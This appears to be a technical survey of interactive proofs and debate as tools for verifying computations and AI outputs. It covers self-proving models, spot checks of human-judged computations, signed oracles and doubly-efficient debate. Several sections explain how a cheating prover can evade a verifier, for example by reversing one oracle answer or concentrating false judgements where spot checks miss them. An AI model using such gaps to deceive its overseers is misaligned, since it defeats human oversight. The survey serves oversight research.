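*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) applies the method to model checking, which decides whether a system with given states and transitions meets a specification. For example, the specification might be that a safe state is reachable from every initial state. To check this, the solver starts with the set of safe states, adds every state that can reach the set in one step, and repeats until the set stops growing. It stores each set as a decision diagram.

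The prover sends a record of these operations, including the claim that the last two sets are equal. To test that claim, the verifier asks for the values of both sets' multilinear extensions at the same random point. If the sets differ, the values almost certainly differ. The verifier's time depends on the number of operations in the record, not on how long each operation took. In the worst case the record is exponentially long, but it is usually much shorter than the computation.

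With its time limited to 15 minutes, the prover took between 1 and 2.8 times as long as iSMC's own solver, and the verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds. The certification method slows that solver down, so a user deciding whether to switch would care more about the comparison with NuSMV, an established model checker, which showed an average slowdown of 5.84.

### Proving that resolution succeeded

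The leading solvers for unsatisfiable formulas do not use decision diagrams. Many of their methods build on resolution, a rule that derives the clause $A \vee B$ from $x \vee A$ and $\neg x \vee B$. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when repeated resolution can derive the empty clause, which is always false. The sequence of clauses is a certificate of unsatisfiability, and the largest certificates at recent solver competitions approach a terabyte.

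The 2024 protocol works with the Davis–Putnam procedure, a 1960 method that removes variables one by one. To remove $x$, it resolves every clause that contains $x$ with every clause that contains $\neg x$, then discards the originals. The prover needs a polynomial operation with the same effect, but the usual arithmetization does not allow one. It turns both $x$ and $\neg x$ into linear expressions, so the polynomial mixes the two kinds of clause in the same coefficients.

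Czerner and colleagues avoid this by translating $x$ into $1-x$ and $\neg x$ into $x^3$. "Or" becomes multiplication and "and" becomes addition, so an assignment satisfies the formula exactly when the value is 0. Let $a$ be the sum of what remains of the clauses with $x$ after removing $x$, let $b$ be the same for the clauses with $\neg x$, and let $c$ be the sum of all other clauses. The formula's polynomial is

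$$(1-x)\,a + x^3\,b + c \;=\; b\,x^3 - a\,x + (a+c).$$

Now the coefficient of $x^3$ gives $b$ and the coefficient of $x$ gives $a$. The next polynomial is $ab+c$, and multiplying out $ab$ gives one term for each pair of clauses that the procedure resolves. For the contradictory formula $x \wedge \neg x$, both $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $c$ is 0, so the result is 1, which stands for the empty clause. Further rounds reduce the higher powers that appear when a clause contains the same variable twice.

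The experiment used 108 unsatisfiable formulas from 15 families known to be difficult, such as the claim that $n+1$ pigeons fit into $n$ holes with at most one in each. The program solved 79 of them within 20 minutes. Its prover was slower than plain Davis–Putnam by a nearly constant factor, but its memory use grew quadratically because the procedure produces formulas in one order and the verifier queries them in reverse. In total for the 79 formulas, the verifier took about one ten-thousandth of the time that a conventional checker needed for the resolution proofs.

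A prover that tests ten million assignments per second could handle at most 33 variables in 20 minutes, while this one handled more than 50. Modern solvers are still several orders of magnitude faster than Davis–Putnam, and the paper claims no practical benefit for them yet.

Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, extend the approach to resolution proofs in which the steps come in any order. Their protocol, ResCertify, encodes the proof itself. One polynomial gives the value of clause number $j$ under any assignment, and two others give the numbers of the two earlier clauses from which it follows. If $p_j$ is the polynomial for clause $j$, and $k$ and $l$ are the numbers of the earlier clauses, the verifier needs to know that

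$$p_k\,p_l\,(1-p_j) = 0$$

on all 0/1 inputs. This means that no assignment satisfies both earlier clauses but not the new one. The verifier also checks that the list starts with the formula's clauses and includes the empty clause, and that no step relies on a later one.

In sum-check, the verifier computes the last value from the formula. In ResCertify, the last questions are about the resolution proof. Because the verifier has never read this proof and a formula can have many, a cheating prover could invent one to fit the questions. The verifier therefore asks three questions of a second prover that does not see the rest of the conversation. A separate test is also needed to check that the second prover's answers come from multilinear polynomials. In an argument system, a cryptographic commitment could fix the polynomials in advance instead.

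The program finished within an hour on all but 16 of 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables. The prover took about 150 times as long as picosat, the solver that found the resolution proofs. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, a conventional checker, and received about a thousandth as much data. But the program omits the multilinearity test and assumes that the answers have the right form, so the timings do not include everything the soundness proof requires. Picosat and tracecheck are also no longer state of the art, and an interactive proof for DRAT, the proof format that modern solvers use, remains an open problem.

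### Circuits with a linear-time prover

Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler cut the honest prover's running time in the Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol from polynomial to about $S\log S$ steps for a circuit of $S$ gates. Their prover makes one pass through the gates per round, or 40 passes for a layer of a million gates. Thaler later reduced the time to proportional to $S$ for circuits with regular wiring. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that these provers may need a logarithmic or constant factor more time than the computation itself.

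For any layered circuit, the prover can remove the logarithm by separating the two sums. Consider the multiplication gates in a layer, whose part of the claim is a sum over $b$ and $c$ of $M(z,b,c)\,V(b)\,V(c)$. The prover first computes, for every label $b$,

$$H(b) = \sum_c M(z,b,c)\,V(c),$$

which takes one pass through the gates because each gate contributes to only one entry. What remains is the sum of $H(b)\,V(b)$ over all $b$. The prover folds the two tables after each round. Once the verifier has fixed all the bits of $b$, a second pass produces the corresponding table for $c$. Addition gates work the same way. Two passes and some folding therefore replace the 40 passes.

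### Proofs that a neural network ran as stated

A neural network is a layered computation, and most of its work consists of multiplying matrices. For this operation the prover can do even better than time proportional to the number of gates. Let $C = AB$, and label the rows and columns by bits. The multilinear extensions satisfy

$$C(r,s) = \sum_j A(r,j)\,B(j,s).$$

The verifier picks random points $r$ and $s$, and sum-check verifies the single value $C(r,s)$. In a small example,

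$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $r=3$, the rows of the first matrix fold into $-2\cdot(1,2)+3\cdot(3,4) = (7,8)$. With $s=2$, the columns of the second fold into $-(5,7)+2\cdot(6,8) = (7,9)$. The product matrix folds into 121, which equals $7\cdot 7+8\cdot 9$, so the claim about its four entries is reduced to a claim about one sum of two products.

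The savings grow with the size of the matrices. Suppose a layer of a language model multiplies the data for 1,024 pieces of text by a $4{,}096\times 4{,}096$ matrix of weights, the numbers set by training. The multiplication takes about 17 billion elementary products. Folding both matrices takes about 21 million, and the sum-check that follows adds thousands. If the model processes one piece of text at a time, the layer takes about 17 million products for each piece, and proving each piece separately would take about as many again. The prover can avoid this by waiting until the text is complete and proving all the steps together.

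These counts are a poor guide to the running time of a complete proof. The prover computes modulo a large prime, while ordinary inference uses low-precision numbers on hardware built for them. The parties must therefore agree on exact rounding rules, and the proof must cover every rounding step. Networks also apply functions that are not low-degree polynomials, such as replacing negative numbers by 0. A processor does this in one instruction, but a prover may have to break the number into bits or look it up in a table. If the weights are secret, the prover must also commit to them cryptographically, because the verifier needs the value of their multilinear extension at a random point.

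Such a proof shows that a particular network produces a particular output on a particular input. This helps a customer who suspects that a company runs a smaller model than it advertises. It does not show that the output is true. If a network wrongly answers that a defence works against every attack, an honest prover can still convince the verifier that the network gave this answer. To prove the claim about the defence, the prover would have to arithmetize the claim itself, as Shen's protocol does.

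### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed training a model to prove that its answers are correct. A self-proving model gives an answer and then acts as the prover in an interactive proof with a fixed verifier. Soundness holds against every prover, as usual, but completeness is weaker than usual because the model only has to give a correct answer and prove it with high probability over inputs drawn from a given distribution. Chen and colleagues note that the method applies to computations that already have interactive proofs.

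One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 30 and 42, the model outputs 6 with the coefficients 3 and $-2$. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that $3\cdot 30-2\cdot 42 = 6$. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 divides the left side, so none can be larger than 6. If the model output 3 instead, no coefficients would pass the check, because every integer combination of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6. The verifier accepts only correct answers, however poorly the model was trained.

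Amit and colleagues train such models by transcript learning or by reinforcement learning from verifier feedback. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations in which the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. Transcript learning needs an honest prover to produce the examples. This is easy for common divisors, because Euclid's algorithm finds the coefficients quickly, but it takes a lot of computation for quantified formulas. Reinforcement learning needs no examples, but the model learns nothing until the verifier accepts some of its attempts.

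Long protocols are hard for a model that makes occasional errors. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, Shen's protocol has 5,150 rounds, and one wrong polynomial is almost certain to ruin the proof of a true claim. If each message were right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the model would complete the proof only 0.6% of the time. A mistake would not make the verifier accept a false claim, so the model could try again, but it would need about 170 attempts on average to succeed.

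Training cannot remove the worst-case obstacle, because a model that could prove every true quantified formula could be combined with the verifier to decide whether any given quantified formula is true. The definition of a self-proving model allows for this by requiring success only on most inputs from a distribution. Only testing can show whether a trained model succeeds that often on a given distribution.

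In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier as well, so the approach can be used for tasks where nobody has designed a proof system. They treat the prover and the verifier as players in a game and study when its equilibria, where neither player gains by changing strategy, correspond to valid proof systems. The theory does not guarantee that training reaches such an equilibrium. A learned verifier that rejects every false claim in an experiment may still accept one from a new prover. The verifier only needs to question the larger model, not inspect its internal workings. Other researchers have obtained stronger guarantees by examining those workings, but according to *Neural Interactive Proofs* that approach does not yet scale to comparable problems.

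*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes methods that limit false acceptance for every prover strategy from those that limit only the average error over a set of tasks. Self-proving models meet the stricter standard because their verifier is a fixed algorithm that has been proven sound. The proof assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, which a person reviewing a model's answer may fail to do.

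## Single-prover protocols when the verifier relies on human judgement

Even a person who never made a mistake could not act as the verifier for many important claims, because the protocols described so far all start from a formula, a circuit or a program. The claim "this response contains the attack", for example, may mean only that an experienced engineer would say so, and nobody can write down the engineer's judgement as a formula.

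Complexity theorists represent such a judge by an oracle, the kind of black box that Sipser and Fortnow used. Here the oracle is a function $O$ that takes a question as a string of bits and returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". $C^O$ denotes a computation $C$ that consults the oracle. Chen and colleagues model $C$ as a circuit in which some gates pass a question to the oracle and output its answer. In one of their examples, a language model drafts a long legal contract and a human expert judges whether each passage is correct. An oracle can also represent a database, the web or a laboratory test.

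This model idealizes human judges, because an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. People often don't.

### Where Shamir's protocol stops working

The claim that the defender can always disconnect the right machine used the formula $x = y$ to express that disconnecting machine $y$ contains an attack on machine $x$. Suppose a judge decides this instead, so that an oracle $O(x,y)$ replaces the formula. The prover can still compute its polynomials by asking the judge about all four combinations of $x$ and $y$. But at the end of the run, the verifier must compute $g(3,4)$ by itself. It no longer has a formula such as $1-x-y+2xy$ into which it can substitute 3 and 4, and the judge cannot help because only 0 and 1 stand for machines.

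The multilinear extension of the judge's answers does have a value at this point:

$$g(3,4) = 6\,O(0,0) - 8\,O(0,1) - 9\,O(1,0) + 12\,O(1,1).$$

The verifier could compute the value by asking all four questions, but a claim with $k$ bits requires $2^k$ questions. For the game of 40 single-bit moves, that means about a trillion judgements, enough to evaluate the whole game tree without a prover. If the verifier accepts the value from the prover instead, a cheating prover can send whatever number fits its last claim.

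Letting the black box answer questions about field points is not enough either, because its answers at those points would have to lie on the same low-degree polynomial as its answers to real questions. A random function's answers almost never fit such a polynomial.

### Oracles that defeat every protocol

In 1988, Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some coNP problems have no interactive proof, which shows that a cleverer protocol cannot solve this problem in general. Such oracles exist for a simple reason. Suppose the claim is that the judge would answer "no" to all $2^n$ questions of the form "does attack $z$ get through?" If the claim is true, the honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least $2/3$. The verifier has time for only $q$ questions, so there is some attack $z$ that it asks about with probability at most $q/2^n$.

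Suppose the judge's answer for this one attack is "yes". The claim is then false, but a cheating prover can behave exactly as the honest prover would if every answer were "no". The verifier can detect the difference only by asking about $z$, so it accepts with probability at least $2/3 - q/2^n$. With $n = 100$ and a million questions, this bound is within $10^{-24}$ of $2/3$, but soundness requires the verifier to accept with probability at most $1/3$. Repeating the construction for each verifier in turn, with questions of a different length each time, gives one oracle that defeats every verifier.

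Fortnow and Sipser designed their oracle for this purpose, but in 1994 Chang, Chor, Goldreich and four others showed that typical black boxes cause the same trouble. As Goldreich (2003) summarizes the result, coNP is not contained in IP relative to a random oracle, whose answers are like independent coin tosses. Without an oracle, coNP is contained in IP, so the result also refuted the Random Oracle Hypothesis, which held that relations between complexity classes relative to a random oracle also hold without one.

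### The relativization heuristic

In *The need to relativise in debate* (2025), the Alignment Team at the UK government's AI Security Institute concluded from these results that an interactive proof result must relativize to matter for AI safety, because human verifiers resemble oracles. One can ask them questions, but one can't write them down as a Boolean circuit or ask them about field elements. Shamir's theorem does not relativize. The team's remedy is to use two competing provers, whose game needs the judge only for the position it reaches.

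The team presents this only as a heuristic and does not define exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result. Someone may find an application that breaks the heuristic, which the team would welcome because non-relativizing techniques are often more powerful. The heuristic also applies only to messy tasks that something like a human must check. If a fixed program can do the checking, as with self-proving models, other techniques are available. For example, if a formal specification defines which network states are safe, the verifier can evaluate the specification at field points, and Shamir's protocol can be used again. People then need to judge only once whether the specification describes what they want.

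A result that relativizes may still be useless for AI safety, because giving the prover and the verifier the same oracle models the limits of human intuition but not the limits of an AI system's own intuition.

### The impossibility of checking every computation cheaply

The oracle results concern claims about exponentially many questions. A more modest goal is to check a computation that consults the judge 10,000 times while asking the judge only a few hundred questions. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can do this for every computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) explains that the proof uses a random oracle. The result holds even if the parties interact and soundness is required only against bounded provers.

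Suppose that a computation asks an oracle with random answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and accepts if the number of "yes" answers is even. A cheating prover picks one question at random and runs the honest prover's program with the oracle's answer to that question reversed. The program then produces a flawless proof of the wrong result. The verifier can detect this only by asking the oracle that question, and it can't learn from the conversation which question that is. If it asks 100 of the 10,000 questions, it has at most a 1% chance of catching the prover.

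Barbara, Chiesa and Guan give a small alternating claim as an example. It concerns a table with a row for each of $2^m$ possible molecules and a column for each of $m$ laboratory tests, where 0 means that the molecule passed the test. The claim is that some row contains only zeros. Changing one answer is enough to turn a successful molecule into a failure.

### Spot checks for robust computations

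The impossibility result covers all computations at once, so it may not apply to special kinds. Chen and colleagues consider robust computations. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change.

If the judge says "yes" in 6,000 of 10,000 judgements, a majority vote tolerates 9% errors, because 900 changed answers still leave at least 5,100 "yes" answers. If the judge says "yes" only 5,001 times, changing one "yes" to "no" removes the majority.

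Under the definition of robustness, changing an answer also updates any later questions that depend on it. Truthful answers to the new questions do not count as further changes. A computation with thousands of questions can therefore fail to be robust if changing one early answer alters the later questions and leads to a different result.

The simplest protocol for robust computations is an argument system. Suppose the computation asks $L$ questions:

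1. The verifier sends the description of a randomly chosen hash function.
2. The prover runs the whole computation and lists all $L$ questions with the oracle's answers. It builds a hash tree over this list and sends the root.
3. The prover uses Kilian's protocol, the hash-based argument system for NP claims, to show that it knows a list with this root that makes the computation accept. When the computation takes its answers from the list, it must ask exactly the questions listed there.
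4. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ positions in the list at random, and the prover opens them. The verifier checks the hashes and puts each of these questions to the oracle itself.
5. The verifier accepts if the proof in step 3 is valid and the oracle confirms every opened answer.

Step 3 works without the oracle because the list takes the oracle's place. The claim is then an ordinary NP claim, with the list as its witness. Without step 3, a prover could list correct answers to irrelevant questions, and without step 4, it could invent the answers. As in Kilian's protocol, the prover must send the root before it learns the positions.

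If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the listed answers are wrong, all the spot checks miss them with probability at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le e^{-2} \approx 0.135.$$

If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong, robustness guarantees that the computation gives the same result as it would with the true answers, so it still rejects a false claim. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and the verifier checks 200 answers at random. If more than 1% are wrong, the probability that it finds no wrong answer is at most $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13. With about 2,100 checks, this probability falls below one in a billion. These bounds are the same whether the computation consulted the judge 10,000 times or 10 million times.

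### The honest prover's answers

The honest prover needs the oracle's answer to every question. It can look the answers up if the oracle is a database, but if the oracle is a person, asking 10 million questions would defeat the purpose of the protocol. An AI system acting as the prover would therefore have to predict the person's answers.

Wrong predictions can make the verifier reject a true claim. If 0.1% of the predictions are wrong, 200 random checks all succeed with probability 82%. If 1% are wrong, this falls to 13%. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to tell an honest prover with occasional errors from a cheating one. The judge can also be inconsistent, so even a perfect record of earlier answers may not match what the judge says when the verifier asks again.

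### Proofs without hashing

Chen and colleagues also construct protocols that are sound against cheating provers with unlimited computing power, provided the computation is robust. These protocols use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long text and is required to reject only texts that differ in many places from every acceptable text. Here the text is the list of questions and answers. If the claim is false, robustness ensures that the true list differs in many places from every list that would make the computation accept.

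The verifier does not have the list of questions and answers, so it must get them from the prover. It can check each answer with the oracle, but a cheating prover might replace a question with another whose true answer is more convenient. If none of the questions depends on earlier answers, the prover can use the Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol to show that they are the questions the computation generates.

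If questions depend on earlier answers, checking the questions also requires oracle answers. The protocol then sorts the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from earlier levels, and works backwards with a proof of proximity for each level. But many lists lie close to the true one, and a cheating prover could switch between them from one proof to the next. To prevent this, the prover first sends a checksum for each level, which at most one nearby list matches, as with the columns in batch verification.

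### Oracles with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues' other approach makes an assumption about the oracle instead of the computation. The assumption is that the oracle's answers are values of a low-degree polynomial $P$ over a finite field, and that the parties can also query $P$ at field points that do not correspond to real questions. The verifier then needs only one oracle query, even if the computation is not robust.

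The prover numbers the computation's questions and finds a polynomial $G$ such that $G(i)$ is question $i$. It also computes the polynomial $F(z) = P(G(z))$, so that $F(i)$ is the answer to question $i$. It commits to both polynomials and uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random field element $u$, has the prover open $G(u)$ and $F(u)$, and asks the oracle whether $P(G(u)) = F(u)$.

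If $P(z) = z^2+1$ modulo 17, the two questions 2 and 5 have answers 5 and 9. The honest prover uses $G(z) = 3z-1$ and $F(z) = 9z^2-6z+2$. A dishonest prover could claim that the second answer is 10 by sending $5z$ instead of $F$, which gives 5 at $z=1$ and 10 at $z=2$. If the verifier draws $u = 3$, the prover opens $G(3) = 8$ and claims 15 as the answer. The oracle returns $8^2+1 = 65$, which is 14 modulo 17, and the verifier rejects. The polynomials $F$ and $5z$ agree only at 1 and 4, so the verifier would catch this lie at 15 of the 17 points.

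If the computation involves $S$ questions and $P$ has degree $\delta$, a false $F$ agrees with $P(G(z))$ on at most $S\delta$ points. With a million questions, degree 100 and a field of $2^{128}$ elements, the verifier misses the error with probability below $10^{-30}$.

A human judge cannot take the oracle's place here, because the verifier makes its one query at a random field point, which almost never encodes a real question. A database is more suitable, because anyone who holds the whole table can compute its multilinear extension at any field point. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn.

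### What the verifier saves

Let $n$ be the input length, $D$ the circuit's depth, and $d$ the number of levels of questions. Leaving out logarithmic factors, and factors for the length of the questions and the desired level of security, Chen and colleagues' protocols have these costs:

| Setting | Sound against | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one level | every prover | $\varepsilon LD + 1/\varepsilon + n$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $D$ |
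| Robust, $d$ levels | every prover | $d(\varepsilon LD + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ | $d/\varepsilon$ | $dD$ |
| Robust, any number of levels | bounded provers | $1/\varepsilon + n$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | bounded provers | $n$ | 1 | logarithmic in $n$ |

In all four protocols, the honest prover runs in time polynomial in the size of the circuit.

In the first two rows, the verifier can make fewer oracle queries by using more computing time. A computation that tolerates 1% wrong answers also tolerates 0.01%, so the verifier may use either value of $\varepsilon$. With a million questions in one level and a depth of 100, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ gives about 100 queries and a million steps, while $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$ gives about 10,000 queries and 20,000 steps, ignoring constants and the time to read the input. If the oracle is a person, the option with fewer queries is almost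 certainly better.

### Universal claims are not robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that changes with a few of their answers would be unreliable. But many safety claims depend on every answer, since one bad clause can ruin a contract and one successful attack can defeat a defence.

Suppose a claim is true only if the judge says "yes" to all $L$ questions. Changing one answer to "no" then makes a true claim false, so the computation is not $\varepsilon$-robust for any $\varepsilon$ of $1/L$ or more. For smaller values, the definition allows no changes and is trivially satisfied, but the verifier would then need more than $2L$ spot checks, so asking all $L$ questions would take less work.

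Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. By the same definition, this does not help with universal claims. If five people answer each of 10,000 questions, changing three of the 50,000 answers is enough to reverse one majority and therefore the final result. That is 0.006% of the answers, compared with 0.01% when each question is answered once. Repetition protects against scattered mistakes, but a cheating prover can put all its false answers under the same question.

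*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) uses a weaker condition that suits such claims better. It requires only that the computation not accept a false claim unless at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle answers are wrong. A false universal claim meets this condition if the judge would say "no" to at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions. Spot checks can therefore distinguish a defence that stops every attack from one that fails against 1% of them, but they cannot rule out a single fatal attack, which is enough for an attacker to succeed.

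Alternating claims have the same weakness. Suppose a person judges the final positions in the game of 40 single-bit moves and would say that player E has lost in all $2^{40}$ of them. A cheating prover can claim that E can force a win by giving false answers only for the $2^{20}$ positions that one strategy can reach, about one in a million. No other set of judgements would force the prover to lie about more positions, but the verifier would still need about two million spot checks. At one per minute, these would take the judge about four years without a break. The honest prover would need all $1.1$ trillion judgements.

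Shamir's protocol handles equally fragile formulas because arithmetization spreads a single error over almost every field point. Spot-checking human judgements does not spread errors this way.

### Signed answers

A signed oracle removes the need for robustness. It attaches to every answer a digital signature that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The prover shows that it has validly signed answers that make the computation accept. Even one false answer would require a forged signature, so this works for universal claims too, and the verifier need not consult the oracle. Chiesa and colleagues, and independently Goldwasser and Kalai, proposed this approach for verifying AI outputs. Both proposals rely on the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the secret key safe.

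Signatures save the verifier's time but not the judge's, since the judge has to answer and sign every query the computation makes. This is practical if the judge is a database or an automated laboratory. Spot checks could save a human judge work by letting an AI system predict most of the answers, but requiring signatures rules this out.

Goldwasser and Kalai also replace the conversation in the spot-check protocol with a single proof that the prover can update as the computation continues. This suits an AI system that receives new instructions during a long task. The verifier holds a secret key that hides which answers it will check. Anyone can check the proof if the oracles are signed, but otherwise some secrecy is hard to avoid. Goldwasser and Kalai show that a deterministic public check with short public parameters cannot make far fewer oracle queries than the computation does, even if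 the computation is a majority vote with a clear margin.

### Tasks that nobody can describe

It is not yet clear how many real oversight tasks meet these protocols' conditions. Chen and colleagues call for experiments to find out which tasks are robust and whether the protocols run efficiently in practice. They also ask whether a theoretical model can capture the idea that redundancy creates robustness, and whether other assumptions about the computation or the oracle would be enough.

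Another of their open questions is how to verify a task when nobody can describe the computation. In all their protocols, the verifier knows the computation $C$ and lacks only the resources to run it. For the contract, $C$ might be "ask the expert about each passage and accept if every answer is yes". But if the task is to judge whether a research plan is sound, perhaps nobody knows which smaller questions to ask or how to combine the answers. The prover then has no agreed computation to prove anything about, even if a human expert is available to answer every question.

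## Debate between two provers with bounded computing power

In debate, two competing provers argue opposite sides before a verifier. Random spot checks usually miss a single false judgement among ten thousand, but a rival who gains by exposing it can point the verifier straight to it. Below, the proponent is the prover who defends a claim, and the opponent is the one who attacks it.

A quantified formula already defines a debate of this kind. The proponent picks the values of the "there is" variables, the opponent picks the values of the "for all" variables, and the verifier then evaluates $\varphi$ to see who has won.

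The verifier needs no polynomials or random numbers, and it evaluates $\varphi$ only at a position the players have reached. A human judge can therefore replace $\varphi$, because the one remaining question is about a real attack and a real response. If a person judges the final positions of the game of 40 single-bit moves, spot checks may require about two million judgements, while a debate requires one.

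Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to play such games before human judges. They pointed out that with optimal play and a polynomial-time judge, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. The underlying mathematics comes from Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, who had shown that polynomial-time computation with alternating choices is as powerful as computation with polynomial memory. Debate can decide no problems outside PSPACE. The proof is the tree argument for interactive proofs, but with a minimum at the opponent's turns instead of an average. Both the upper and lower bounds hold with any oracle, since neither proof uses the structure of $\varphi$.

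The number of statements in a debate determines which problems it can decide. With no statements, the judge can decide the problems in P, and a single statement extends this to NP. Each fixed number of statements corresponds to a level of the polynomial hierarchy, and the number must grow with the input for debate to decide every problem in PSPACE.

Complexity theorists had also studied refereed games, in which the verifier can question each of two competing provers without the other hearing. With polynomially many turns, these games can decide every problem solvable in exponential time. But according to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian's proof uses arithmetization, so it doesn't carry over to a human judge. If the verifier hides nothing from the provers, the games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, according to the catalogue entry *Class Description*.

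### What the opponent replaces

Sum-check needs polynomials because a verifier that repeatedly chooses at random between two half-sums catches a single error with probability only $2^{-n}$. In a debate, an opponent who knows which half is false can point it out, so the verifier does not have to choose at random.

The formula $\varphi = (x_1 \vee x_2)\wedge\neg x_3$ has 3 satisfying assignments. Suppose the proponent claims 4 and splits them into 1 with $x_1=0$ and 3 with $x_1=1$. The correct numbers are 1 and 2, so the opponent picks $x_1=1$. The proponent now splits the 3 into 2 with $x_2=0$ and 1 with $x_2=1$. The correct numbers are 1 and 1, so the opponent picks $x_2=0$. To defend 2, the proponent has to claim that both values of $x_3$ satisfy the formula. The opponent picks $x_3=1$, and the verifier evaluates $\varphi(1,0,1)$, gets 0 and rejects.

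The coin-tossing verifier would have followed this path with probability 1/8. With the opponent's help, it always finds the error, even if the formula has 100 variables and only one assignment is wrong. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count primes, with the judge adding a few numbers and testing one number at the end.

Unlike in sum-check, the verifier depends on the opponent's help. The verifier rejects a false claim only if the opponent finds the false half every time.

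### The cost of perfect play

An honest prover needs a strategy that wins against every opponent. When the debate is about a count, both provers must know the true half-sums, which may again take exponential time to compute. When it is about a game, they need only find good moves, so being good at the game directly helps them debate. A strong Go program can debate a Go position by playing on from it, and a novice can judge the result from the final score. Shen's prover, by contrast, has to evaluate positions that no sensible player would reach.

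There is probably no efficient strategy for playing every such game perfectly. If both sides had polynomial-time winning strategies, a single computer could play both sides and decide TQBF in polynomial time, as it could with a fast honest prover. Even an efficient strategy for the proponent alone would be surprising, because a line of play that beats it would be short evidence that the formula is false.

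Imperfect players can still help a weak judge. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that recognizes handwritten digits from a few pixels, and two players took turns revealing pixels to argue for different digits. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with 6 pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with 4. The player arguing for the wrong digit had to name it in advance, and did much better without that rule. The players chose pixels using a search that could consult the judge thousands of times per move, which debaters can't do with a human judge.

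### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limit the claims in order to make the honest provers efficient. They start from a program $M$ that consults the judge and would settle the claim in polynomial time, if only someone could afford all the judgements. For a contract, $M$ might ask an expert about each of 10,000 passages. A debate protocol prescribes an honest strategy for each side and has to meet two conditions, with $c > 1/2 > s$:

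- Completeness: if the claim is true, the honest proponent makes the verifier accept with probability at least $c$, whatever the opponent does.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the honest opponent keeps the probability of acceptance down to at most $s$, whatever the proponent does.

A debate is doubly efficient if both honest strategies run in polynomial time while the verifier does far less work and asks the judge few questions. The dishonest side may have unlimited computing power. Unlike in an interactive proof, soundness here depends on an honest opponent taking part.

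The provers again have to predict what a person would say, and only the verifier's questions go to real people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend to use the human judgements for training. Once the models are in use, nobody consults a person, and the proponent's answer stands unless the opponent objects.

Let $M$ run for $T$ steps with $S$ bits of memory and ask questions of length $\ell$, and let $K$ measure how sensitive its result is to small changes in an uncertain judge's answers. Up to constant factors, the protocols have these costs:

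| Protocol | Honest provers' time | Verifier's time | Questions to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | $T\log T$ | $S\log T$ | constant |
| Cross-examination | $T\log T$ | $\ell\log T$ | constant |
| Uncertain judge | $K^2\,T\log T$ | $K^2+\ell\log T$ | $K^2$ |

### Halving a computation

The halving protocol takes up the midpoints of Barrington and Maciel, but the opponent chooses where to look. The proponent claims that $M$ gets from its starting state to an accepting state in $T$ steps. Then:

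1. The proponent states the memory state halfway through the disputed stretch.
2. The opponent says which half is false, and the debate continues with that half.
3. When a single step is left, the verifier checks it. If the step is a question to the judge, the verifier asks the judge.

The honest opponent runs $M$ over the first half. If the result differs from the claimed state, it picks the first half. Otherwise, it picks the second. Its simulations take fewer than $T$ steps in total because each is half as long as the one before.

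Suppose $M$ asks the judge eight questions and counts the "yes" answers. The true answers are yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes, no, yes, which makes 5, but the proponent claims 6:

| Disputed questions | Claimed count, start to end | Stated count in the middle | Opponent's count in the middle | Opponent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0 to 6 | 3 | 3 | second half |
| 5 to 8 | 3 to 6 | 5 | 4 | first half |
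| 5 to 6 | 3 to 5 | 4 | 3 | first half |

Only question 5 is left, where the proponent's count rises from 3 to 4. The verifier asks the judge this question, gets the answer "no" and rejects.

A debate over a computation of a million steps takes 20 halvings and at most one question to the judge. The method works however easily a single error can change the result. For example, no single-prover protocol that requires little work can decide whether the number of "yes" answers among 10,000 is even, but a debate can do so with 14 halvings and one judgement.

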